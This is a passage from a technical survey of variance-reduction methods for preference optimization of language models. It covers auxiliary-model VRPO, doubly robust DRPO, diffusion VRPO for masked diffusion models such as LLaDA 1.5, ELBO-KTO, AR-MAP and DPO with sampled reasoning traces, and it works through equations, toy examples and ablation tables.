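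The same calculation applies to the gradient of a training step, although the theorem doesn't cover it. At the start of training, the policy predicts 50% for every pair. If people prefer one response to the other 70% of the time in every pair, the correction can remove at most 16% of the gradient noise. With four fresh pairs per stored pair, each step also processes five times as many pairs. DPO could use the same computation for a batch five times as large, which would reduce all the gradient noise by 80%. A larger batch is therefore a better way to make steps less noisy than auxiliary-model VRPO, whenever the dataset has enough labelled pairs to fill it. The advantage of auxiliary-model VRPO is that it can reduce the noise from having a finite dataset, which a larger batch cannot do.

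### Results on dialogue and summaries

On Anthropic's dialogue data, auxiliary-model VRPO won 78% to 81% of comparisons with DPO and 53% to 64% of those with Dr. DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-corrected win rate was 92.95%, compared with 92.16% for the next-best method. The benchmark has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about one percentage point, so the two methods are effectively tied.

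The gains were smaller on Reddit summaries, where the reference policy was wrong. In that case, the predicted losses on stored and fresh pairs do not cancel, and the method depends on its auxiliary model. Double robustness would have protected the method if the auxiliary model had been exactly right, but no model of human preferences is exactly right.

### A doubly robust estimate of the policy's win rate

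*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, introduces doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). DRPO estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference policy's and trains the policy to increase that rate, subject to a KL penalty, rather than correcting the DPO loss. IPO has the same objective when data are unlimited.

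For one stored pair, with $\rho(y) = \pi(y\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ as the importance ratio, the estimate is

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat q(y,y_a)\big]}_{\text{preference model's estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\big[\rho(y_1)-\rho(y_2)\big]\big(z-\hat q(y_1,y_2)\big)}_{\text{correction from the label}}.$$

The preference model compares the policy's new responses with the stored ones, and the result is corrected in proportion to the difference between the label and the model's prediction.

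For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy writes each half the time, the policy writes A 80% of the time, and people prefer A to B 70% of the time. Counting ties as half a win, the policy's true win rate is 56%. A preference model that predicts people prefer A 90% of the time would estimate 62% without the correction. The table shows the average estimate with the correction, both when the reference policy's probabilities are correct and when it is wrongly assumed to write A 60% of the time.

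| | Correct reference policy | Wrong reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct preference model (70%) | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Wrong preference model (90%) | 56.0% | 57.8% |

Xu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is

$$\text{SEB} + O\Big(\frac{e_q}{n}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{e_\pi}{n}\Big) + O\big(e_q^2\, e_\pi^2\big).$$

SEB is the semiparametric efficiency bound, the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve, and it shrinks as $1/n$. $e_q$ and $e_\pi$ are the root mean squared errors of the preference model and the reference policy. The middle terms are the extra variance from these errors, which also vanishes as the dataset grows. The product term is squared bias, which remains unless the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

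They tested this on film reviews from IMDb, with a sentiment classifier as the source of true preferences. The task was to estimate the win rate of a DPO-trained policy over its starting point. For the wrong preference model they used random numbers between 0 and 1, and for the wrong reference policy they used the model before fine-tuning. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the mean squared errors were:

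| Models | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

The errors are much lower with one correct model than with none. When both are correct, the error falls roughly as $1/n$, as expected. When only the preference model is wrong, the error barely improves after 1,000 pairs and levels off near 0.0166, which corresponds to a typical error of 13 percentage points in the win rate. An unbiased estimate would have kept improving. The likely cause is bias from the cap of 100 that Xu and colleagues put on the importance ratios in this test, because when the preference model's predictions are random, the estimate depends entirely on the correction.

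Training uses a much tighter range, from 0.04 to 2.5, so the correction is weaker in training than in the theory. The proofs also assume that the true ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has a fixed upper limit. For responses of several hundred tokens, that limit can be so large that the guarantee is of little use. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios may have high variance when the policy has moved far from the reference policy.

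DRPO's gradient estimate can be noisy even when its estimate of the win rate is precise. At each update, DRPO samples two or three new responses per prompt from the current policy and multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by the preference model's prediction. This is a form of REINFORCE without a baseline, so the gradient estimate is usually noisier than necessary.

### Where the gains come from

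Xu and colleagues' results also help in judging auxiliary-model VRPO, because Xu and colleagues varied the preference model while keeping the rest of the method fixed. One version of DRPO used a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the other used a general preference model, which represents each response by a vector and can represent cyclic preferences. They trained both from the same base model on the same data. On Anthropic's dialogues, DRPO with the general model did best of all the methods in the direct comparison, while DRPO with Bradley-Terry did only about as well as DPO. On this dataset, double robustness therefore brought a clear gain over DPO only when combined with the richer preference model.

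On summaries, by contrast, both versions of DRPO clearly beat DPO and PPO. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to robustness against a wrong reference policy, because the reference policy here was a model fine-tuned on a filtered subset of the data. That is plausible, but DRPO also learns from responses the current policy has just generated, and fresh responses improved results in Apertus without any correction for a wrong reference policy.

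The baselines may also have been weak. Xu and colleagues searched over settings for PPO but ran DPO and most of its variants with the default settings of a standard software library. DRPO with Bradley-Terry won 72.5% of comparisons with Dr. DPO, 65.0% with robust DPO and 98.5% with IPO. The last figure suggests that IPO's training had failed rather than that DRPO had a somewhat better estimator.

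The ranking changed again on AlpacaEval 2.0, after training on the dialogue data. All the fine-tuned models lost heavily to the benchmark's usual opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, so Xu and colleagues replaced its responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. Against this easier opponent, DRPO with the general preference model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.4%. Dr. DPO, which only reweights the DPO loss and uses no second model or new responses, reached 92.2%, even though DRPO is provably efficient. Xu and colleagues suggest that the dialogue data contain mislabelled pairs, which Dr. DPO can handle but their preference model could not.

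Variance reduction probably doesn't explain most of auxiliary-model VRPO's lead over DPO either. If the policy's misfit is moderate, as in the row with 84% and 70%, the theorem's gain is equivalent to having 15% more labels, which seems too little to produce wins in four out of five comparisons. The policy also benefits from training on additional responses, and from learning about them from a model that may capture preferences better than its own implicit reward does. The predictions on fresh pairs are probabilities rather than single labels. A prediction of 80% has a best margin of 1.39, so the fresh pairs discourage the overfitting that single labels cause.

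Two control experiments would separate these explanations. The first is to train on the fresh pairs alone, dropping both parts of the loss that use stored pairs. This removes the control variate but keeps the extra responses, the richer model and the probabilities, so if the results stayed the same, the method would be a form of distillation from the auxiliary model. The second is to give the auxiliary model the same Bradley-Terry form as the policy, which would show how much the results depend on its extra flexibility.

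Auxiliary-model VRPO requires a moderate amount of extra computation. The reference policy and the auxiliary model do not change during training, so a developer can generate the fresh pairs and their predictions once and store them, as with the reference log-probabilities in ordinary DPO. The policy still has to process every fresh pair at each step that uses it. DRPO requires more computation because its new responses come from the current policy, which must generate text throughout training. According to Xu and colleagues, DRPO needs only slightly more computation than PPO, but avoiding PPO's generation loop was one of the original reasons for using DPO.

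## Diffusion language models, where likelihoods must be estimated

An autoregressive model computes the log-probability of a stored response exactly in one pass, and every remedy described so far relies on this. Masked diffusion models can't do this because they can produce the same response by filling in its tokens in many different orders, and summing over all of them takes far too long. DPO must therefore use random estimates of its four log-probabilities, which add evaluation noise to the data noise from the choice of pairs. Zhu and colleagues, who trained the diffusion model LLaDA 1.5, analyzed this noise and proposed diffusion VRPO to reduce it.

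### How a masked diffusion model assigns a probability

A masked diffusion model is trained on texts in which a mask symbol replaces some of the tokens, and it learns to predict the missing tokens from the context on both sides. To write a response, it starts with only masks and fills them in over several steps. It often fills in several tokens per step, which can make it faster than an autoregressive model.

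Suppose a response has two tokens. While both are masked, the model gives the correct first token a probability of 0.1 and the correct second token 0.4. Once either is visible, it gives the other a probability of 0.8. The model produces the response with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if it starts with the first token, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if it starts with the second. If it picks the order at random, the probability of the response is the average, 0.2, and its log-probability is −1.61.

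The exact calculation is easy for two tokens. For a response of $n$ tokens, it must cover on the order of $2^n$ partially masked versions, according to *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025). For 300 tokens, that is about $10^{90}$ versions.

The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). *DUEL* (2026) proves that, for a masked diffusion model, the ELBO is the average log-probability of the response over all orders. In the example, it is the average of $\log 0.08$ and $\log 0.32$, or −1.83. An average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so the ELBO is never above the true log-probability. The two are equal only if every order gives the same probability, which would happen if all the model's predictions came from one consistent distribution. Better training should bring a model closer to that.

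### Estimating the ELBO

The advantage of the ELBO is that random sampling can estimate it without going through the orders one by one. For a response of $L$ tokens, it equals

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{l}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_l}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p(y^i \mid y_l, x)\right].$$

To draw one sample, the software picks a number $l$ between 1 and $L$ at random, masks $l$ randomly chosen tokens to get the text $y_l$, and runs the model once. It then adds up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens at the masked positions and multiplies the sum by $L/l$. In the two-token example, masking both tokens gives $\log 0.1 + \log 0.4 = -3.22$, and masking either one gives $2\log 0.8 = -0.45$. These estimates average to the correct value, −1.83, but each is off by 1.39.

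*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes another common version, which draws a masking level $t$ between 0 and 1, masks each token independently with probability $t$, and divides the sum of the masked tokens' log-probabilities by $t$. The average is the same, but the number of masked tokens now varies too. Suppose each of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −1 and $t$ is 0.1. The number of masked tokens averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so the estimate averages −100 with a standard deviation of 30. Masking exactly 10 tokens would give −100 every time. A theorem by Jia and colleagues shows that, for given token losses, the variance from this source is proportional to $(1-t)/t$, so it is 81 times as large at a masking level of 10% as at 90%. Zhu and colleagues use the version with a fixed number of masked tokens.

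DPO for diffusion models replaces each log-probability in the margin with an ELBO estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = \beta\big[\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\theta}(y_w) - \hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\theta}(y_l) - \hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big].$$

### How noise in the margin becomes bias

The estimated margin is correct on average, apart from the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability. But DPO puts the margin through the sigmoid function, which is curved, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The table shows the effect of an estimate that is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability.

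| True margin | Estimates | Correct weight | Average weight | Correct loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 or 1 | 0.731 | 0.611 | 1.313 | 1.681 |
| 0 | −2 or 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.127 |
| 1 | −1 or 3 | 0.269 | 0.389 | 0.313 | 0.681 |
| 3 | 1 or 5 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.160 |

Noise always raises the average loss and pulls the average weight toward 0.5, so pairs the policy gets wrong receive too little weight and pairs it has already learned receive too much. A pair with a margin of 3 gets almost three times its proper weight. With very heavy noise, nearly every pair would have an average weight of about 0.5, and DPO would no longer give less weight to pairs it has learned.

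With a fixed number of model evaluations, a developer reduces variance more by evaluating many pairs once each than by evaluating fewer pairs repeatedly. But extra pairs don't reduce the bias in the weight, which depends only on the accuracy of each margin estimate. Evaluating the same pair repeatedly can therefore be worthwhile for a diffusion model even when there are plenty of pairs.

### The error analysis behind LLaDA 1.5

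Zhu and colleagues use the law of total variance to split the variance of the estimated loss. For a batch of $m$ pairs it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal{L}}) = \frac{1}{m}\big(V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{est}}\big).$$

Here $V_{\text{data}}$ is the data noise and $V_{\text{est}}$ is the evaluation noise from estimating the ELBOs. For each pair, the function $-\log\sigma$ never changes faster than its argument, so an error in the margin can't cause a larger error in the loss. From this, Zhu and colleagues derive two bounds:

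$$|\text{bias}| \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)}\Big], \qquad V_{\text{est}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)\big].$$

The variances inside the brackets are over the random masks for one pair, and the averages are over pairs. Reducing the variance of the margin therefore limits both kinds of error.

The bounds are loose. The constant 4 in the variance bound could be 1, because a variance is at most the mean squared distance from any fixed number, including the loss at the true margin. When the noise is small, the bias in the loss is about $\tfrac12\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)$, so it shrinks in proportion to the variance rather than to its square root, as in the first bound. For a true margin of 1 and a variance of 4, this formula gives 0.39, close to the exact value of 0.37 in the table, while the bound gives 2.

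### Three ways to reduce the variance of the margin

The first technique is to average more samples. With $n$ independent samples per ELBO, the variance of the estimate falls as $1/n$ and the computation rises in proportion to $n$.

The second is to spread these samples over as many masking levels as possible. If the software draws $n_t$ levels and $k$ masked texts at each level, the variance of an ELBO estimate is

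$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal{B}}) = \frac{V_{\text{level}}}{n_t} + \frac{V_{\text{mask}}}{n_t k}.$$

$V_{\text{level}}$ is the variance from the choice of level, and $V_{\text{mask}}$ is the average variance from the choice of masked positions at a given level. Four evaluations reduce the $V_{\text{mask}}$ term to a quarter however they are divided among levels. The $V_{\text{level}}$ term falls to a quarter only if all four use different levels, so the best choice is one masked text per level, which requires no extra computation.

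The third technique, which also adds no computation, is to evaluate the policy and the reference policy on the same masked texts. Suppose the probabilities in the two-token example belong to the reference policy, and training has raised the policy's probabilities from 0.1 to 0.12, from 0.4 to 0.44 and from 0.8 to 0.84.

| Masked text | Policy's estimate | Reference policy's estimate | Difference |
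|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens masked | −2.94 | −3.22 | 0.28 |
| One token masked | −0.35 | −0.45 | 0.10 |

With the same masked text for both policies, the estimated difference is 0.28 or 0.10, close to the true difference in ELBOs of 0.19. With separate masked texts, it could also be −2.49 or 2.87. Sharing the masked text reduces the variance of the difference from 3.6 to 0.008, a factor of more than 400, because most of the error in each estimate comes from how hard the masked text is, and a text that is hard for one policy is hard for the other. Sharing works best when the two policies are similar, and in DPO they start out identical.

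Zhu and colleagues call sharing the random draw "antithetic sampling", but statisticians usually call it common random numbers. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) use the usual name when they describe diffusion VRPO in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. Antithetic sampling normally means drawing two samples whose errors tend to have opposite signs, so that the errors cancel in a sum. In a difference, errors cancel when they have the same sign. *Cord* (2026), a paper on generating text with masked diffusion models, proves that when two estimates depend on the random draw in the same way, sharing the draw lowers the variance of their difference by twice the variance of the part that the draw determines.

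*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) combines sharing with a technique closer to antithetic sampling in the usual sense. It masks some tokens at random, then evaluates a second copy of the text with only the other tokens masked, so every token counts once in each pair of samples.

### Why sharing helps the weight but not the direction

In an update, the gradient for one pair is the weight $\sigma(-\hat\Delta)$ times the gradient of the margin, with a minus sign. Since the reference policy is frozen, its two ELBOs drop out of the margin's gradient:

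$$\nabla_\theta\hat\Delta = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\theta}(y_w) - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\theta}(y_l).$$

The masked texts for the preferred and the rejected response are independent, so the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_\theta\hat\Delta) = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_\theta\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\theta}(y_w)\big) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_\theta\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\theta}(y_l)\big).$$

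The direction of the update does not depend on which masked texts are used to evaluate the reference policy. Using the same masked texts for both policies reduces the noise in the margin, and therefore in the weight, but not in the direction. More samples and more masking levels reduce the noise in both the weight and the direction.

A noisy weight can also do only limited harm, because the weight always lies between 0 and 1. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the margin and $v$ its variance. With a steady weight of 0.5, the variance of the update is $v/4$. If the noise is so strong that the weight is 0 or 1 at random, and we ignore any correlation between weight and direction, the variance rises to $v/2 + \|\bar g\|^2/4$, and more noise in the margin would not increase it further.

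Sharing is more valuable for reducing bias. Zhu and colleagues bound the gradient's bias using one term for the noise in the margin and another for the noise in the margin's gradient. The second term is unnecessary because noise in the margin's gradient would average out if the weight were exact. All of the bias therefore comes from errors in the weight, which sharing reduces.

### What the ablation found

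Zhu and colleagues started from LLaDA 8B Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. They used $\beta = 0.2$, batches of 64 pairs and eight samples per ELBO. Training took about 405 hours on H100 processors, less than 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training. The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, scored higher than the original on all nine of the main benchmarks. Its score rose from 78.6% to 83.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 10.0% to 14.3% on Arena-Hard. On MMLU-Pro, which was not one of the nine, its score fell from 37.0% to 35.7%.

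These gains combine the effects of new data, preference training and variance reduction. To isolate the effect of variance reduction, the team repeated the training with different sampling schemes. The last column of the table gives the average score over the seven benchmarks, in percent. This average was 45.2 before preference training.

| Levels × masked texts per level | Shared with reference | Margin variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard | Average |
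|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 | 46.4 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 | 47.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 | 48.4 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 | 47.2 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 46.5 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 | 47.1 |

Among the five runs with sharing, those with lower margin variance always have higher average scores. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, since each row is a single training run and HumanEval, for example, has only 164 programming problems. The consistent order across all five runs is harder to attribute to chance.

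Eight samples per ELBO take about eight times as much computation as one, and the team did not test whether one-sample training with more pairs or larger batches would have done as well with the same computation. The three shared runs with four samples all used the same amount of computation, and among them, spreading the samples over four levels instead of one raised the average from 46.5 to 47.9.

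The measured variances are rough estimates. Zhu and colleagues used 128 pairs with eight repetitions each, and recorded the gradient for only one layer of the network. The three shared runs with four samples fit the formula for levels and masks fairly well if $V_{\text{level}}$ is about 6.8 and $V_{\text{mask}}$ is about 2. But those values imply a margin variance of about 9 with one sample, and the measured variance was 44.0. The gradient variances, 13.0, 2.5 and 1.6 for one, four and eight samples, are closer to the expected $1/n$ scaling.

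In the run without sharing, the variance of the margin rose about a thousandfold, from 2.2 to 2183.7. Its standard deviation was then about 47, so the weight for a typical pair was close to 0 or 1 more or less at random. But the gradient variance rose only from 2.5 to 10.6, because the weight can't go below 0 or above 1. The average score fell by 0.8 points, though the Arena-Hard score rose from 13.9% to 15.6%, the highest of any run.

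Zhu and colleagues say this is because their techniques improve optimization rather than generalization, and because many other things affect benchmark scores. They also suggest that training without sharing may expose the model to more varied data. That seems unlikely, because the policy learned from four masked texts per response in both cases, and the additional texts went only to the reference policy, which affects only the weight. Chance could explain the Arena-Hard result, since a score near 15% on its 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Random weights may also have helped on this benchmark by continuing to push the policy on pairs it had already learned, much as a smaller $\beta$ would.

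The ablation supports taking more samples and spreading them over levels. The evidence that sharing improves the model is weaker than sharing's effect on the margin would suggest, but sharing is still worth using because it adds no computation.

### Learning from unpaired feedback

Diffusion VRPO needs preference pairs, but many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is an existing method for such data, and Jindal and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models as ELBO-KTO. For a response with the estimated log-ratio $\hat r = \hat{\mathcal{B}}_\theta(y) - \hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the loss is

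$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta s\,[\hat r - \hat b]\big)\Big).$$

Here $s$ is 1 for desirable responses and −1 for undesirable ones, $\lambda$ weights each class, and $\hat b$ is a baseline. The loss falls when a desirable response's log-ratio is above the baseline or an undesirable one's is below it. The original KTO uses an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy as the baseline, but this estimate takes too much computation for a diffusion model. ELBO-KTO instead uses the average of $\hat r$ over the batch.

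The error analysis resembles that of diffusion VRPO. If each $\hat r$ has variance $v$ and any two in a batch of $m$ responses have covariance $c$, then the centered log-ratio $\hat r - \hat b$ has variance

$$\Psi = \frac{m-1}{m}\,(v - c).$$

The bias of the loss is at most $\lambda\beta/4$ times the average of $\sqrt{\Psi}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and a standard deviation of 4, the bias is at most 0.1, on a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. The gradient again has two sources of noise, the weight and the gradient of $\hat r$. Unlike DPO's weight, this one depends on the slope of the sigmoid, which is greatest at the baseline and decreases on both sides. Heavy noise therefore shrinks the average update instead of pulling the weight toward 0.5, as it does in DPO.

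Jindal and colleagues used the same three techniques as Zhu and colleagues. They also suggested sharing random draws among all the responses in a batch, which would raise $c$ and lower $\Psi$, but they did not try it. However, the gradients of two desirable responses enter the update with the same sign, so if the responses share draws, the errors in their gradients may add up instead of averaging out.

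On two datasets, ELBO-KTO's responses won 65.9% and 62.3% of comparisons against LLaDA 8B Instruct's, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and ties counted as half a win. LLaDA 1.5 won 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts. The team notes that comparing ELBO-KTO with LLaDA 1.5 isn't fair, since LLaDA 1.5 was trained on different data.

Adding the baseline raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points in three settings. Jindal and colleagues describe it as a control variate and prove that the batch average is the best baseline for reducing $\Psi$. But variance reduction can account for little of the gain, because with batches of eight and independent draws, subtracting the batch average reduces $v$ by only 12.5%. The more likely reason for the improvement is that the baseline changes the objective. A true control variate leaves the average gradient unchanged, but this baseline sits inside the sigmoid, so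 a desirable response only has to do better than the rest of the batch instead of becoming more probable than under the reference policy.

### Cheaper estimates

*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes that the choice of masking level seems to cause most of the noise in an ELBO estimate, and it replaces the random levels with a few fixed ones. The method, GDPO, borrows from numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve with a weighted sum of the curve's heights at a few well-chosen points. With two points, the standard Gauss–Legendre rule uses masking levels of about 21% and 79%. Only the positions of the masks remain random. In tests against a reference value from 1,024 random samples, the fixed levels gave lower error and variance than random ones.

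*SLIM-RL* (2026) uses the same rule, and according to *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026), GDPO typically needs only two or three levels. All three papers apply their methods to reinforcement learning, but the estimate would work the same way in DPO. If the rough figures from the LLaDA 1.5 ablation are right, fixing the levels would cut the four-sample margin variance from 2.2 to about 0.5. Unlike sharing, it would also make the update's direction less noisy.

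Masking the whole response and running the model once gives an estimate with even less compute. In the two-token example, this estimate is always −3.22 instead of the true −1.61, because the model predicts each token without the other as context. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) identifies this lack of context as a bias in several reinforcement-learning methods.

Developers do not always follow the advice to take many samples. *DIFFA-2* (2026) trains a diffusion model for understanding audio, using diffusion VRPO with four samples and shared masks. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.5 million preference pairs and took a single sample per ELBO. This model writes blocks of 32 tokens from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. With so many pairs, taking one sample each is a sensible way to keep the variance down, but it does not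 reduce the bias in the weight.

In supervised fine-tuning, Bie and colleagues also avoid very low and very high masking levels. The task is trivial at very low levels, the model can learn little beyond how common each token is at very high levels, and the gradients are very noisy at both. Restricting the masking levels in the same way when estimating an ELBO for DPO would reduce the noise but add some bias, because the ELBO is an average over all levels.

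### Tighter estimates

Taking more samples brings an estimate closer to the ELBO, but does not reduce the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability. Zhu and colleagues consider this gap negligible for a well-trained model. *SPG* (2025) argues the opposite: the ELBO is easy to estimate but has a sizable systematic bias.

The gap matters most for rejected responses. The true log-probability must stay above the lower bound when training raises that bound, but it need not fall when training lowers the bound. In the two-token example, suppose training changes the probabilities for the two orders from 0.08 and 0.32 to 0.01 and 0.39. The ELBO falls from −1.83 to −2.77, which would count as clear progress on a rejected response under DPO. But the model is as likely to write the response as before, because the average of the two probabilities is still 0.2. *SPG* addresses this problem in reinforcement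 learning by raising a lower bound for good responses and lowering an upper bound for bad ones.

The ELBO also assumes that the model fills in tokens in random order, but in practice many models start with the tokens they are most confident about. *DUEL* shows that if a fixed rule decides which position comes next, only one order can produce a given response, and the response's exact probability is the product of the token probabilities along that order. DPO would then have no evaluation noise, as with an autoregressive model. However, the calculation needs one pass for every generation step, so a response written in 64 steps would take 64 passes, compared with eight for the samples in LLaDA 1.5.

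Two reinforcement-learning methods try to depend less on the likelihood. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses rewards from an automatic checker to calibrate noisy ELBO differences. *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026) works directly on the model's predictions for masked tokens and never estimates the probability of a whole response.

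### Borrowing the update from an autoregressive model

Many recent diffusion models began as autoregressive ones, which their developers converted through further training. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AR-MAP*, use this to avoid likelihood estimates almost entirely. They run ordinary DPO on the autoregressive original, where log-probabilities are exact, and record how much each parameter changes. They then multiply the changes by a factor $\gamma$ and add them to the diffusion model:

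$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{diffusion}} + \gamma\,\big(W_{\text{AR after DPO}} - W_{\text{AR}}\big).$$

The team chooses the factor, usually between 2 and 4, by checking how often the combined model assigns the higher implicit reward to the preferred response in training pairs. The table gives results for SDAR-8B, a diffusion model converted from Qwen3-8B. "Average" covers six benchmarks, including the four shown.

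| Method | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.3 | 59.4 | 31.3 | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO with ELBO estimates | 90.4 | 66.3 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| Diffusion VRPO | 91.6 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| AR-MAP | 90.8 | 66.4 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

These results are useful evidence about diffusion VRPO because they come from a different team and a different model. VRPO beat DPO with ordinary ELBO estimates by 3.6 points on average, with nearly all of the gain coming from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and a test of truthfulness. The two methods performed about equally on mathematics and following precise instructions.

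AR-MAP's lead depends on choosing a different factor for each benchmark. With a factor of 2 throughout, its average is 69.2, slightly below diffusion VRPO. A single larger factor doesn't help either, because at 3 the GSM8K score falls from 90.8% to 60.4%. The method is therefore a good choice for a model with one main purpose, if the autoregressive original is available, but a general assistant needs one set of parameters that works for all tasks.

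## Reasoning models, where reasoning traces must be sampled

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. Most such models are autoregressive, so one pass still gives the exact log-probability of a particular trace and answer together. But people usually judge only the answer, and the model could have reached it through an enormous number of other traces. The answer's own probability is a sum over all possible traces, which has too many terms to compute. Developers therefore run DPO on the single trace sampled with each answer, which makes the gradient noisier and somewhat biased. Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO) tries to reduce the total error by adding a second gradient, from answers written without a trace.

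### Two versions of the loss

Let $c$ be the trace and $y$ the answer. The policy writes both with probability $\pi(c,y\mid x) = \pi(c\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,c)$, the joint probability. The marginal probability is the chance of getting the answer through any trace:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_c \pi(c,y\mid x).$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this sum has $10^{5000}$ terms for traces of 1,000 tokens alone. If the preference concerns only the answers, the DPO loss should use marginal probabilities, which gives the marginal loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{marg}}$. The usual substitute is the trace-based loss, which uses the joint probability of each answer and its stored trace. The two losses differ only in the implicit reward:

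$$\hat r_{\text{marg}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \hat r_{\text{trace}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c,y\mid x)}.$$

The trace-based loss is ordinary DPO with the trace counted as part of the response, so it needs no new code.

The trace-based loss can train a model to think usefully even when its thoughts are not judged. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write down its thoughts before responding and sampled eight outputs per instruction. A judge that saw only the responses picked the best and the worst, and DPO then trained the model on the full outputs, including the thoughts. Before this training, the prompt to think lowered the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 24.9% to 17.3%. After three rounds of training, the win rate reached 52.5%, while the same procedure without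 thoughts reached at most 48.4% in four rounds.

In some datasets, the model is meant to learn from the traces as well as the answers. The pairs for *Olmo 3* contrast whole outputs from a strong and a weak model, so the preferred trace is usually better too, and the trace-based loss is the natural choice. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) studies which differences between two traces make such pairs effective, including differences in trace quality and in the size of the models that generated them. The marginal loss is the better choice only when the preference is about the answers alone.

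### How a single trace adds bias

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the trace as a hidden variable and write the gradient of an answer's log-probability as an average over traces. In the general case it is

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c,y\mid x).$$

The weights $\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)$ are the posterior probabilities of the traces, or how often the policy uses each trace $c$ when it gives the answer $y$. One trace drawn from this posterior therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. If the policy generated the stored responses, each stored trace is such a draw. On the first step of training, DPO's weight is also 0.5 under either loss, so the trace-based gradient starts out noisy but unbiased.

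Bias appears once the policy changes. Suppose that only two traces lead to a certain answer, with these joint probabilities:

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Answer by either trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Policy after some training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Log-ratio | −0.41 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

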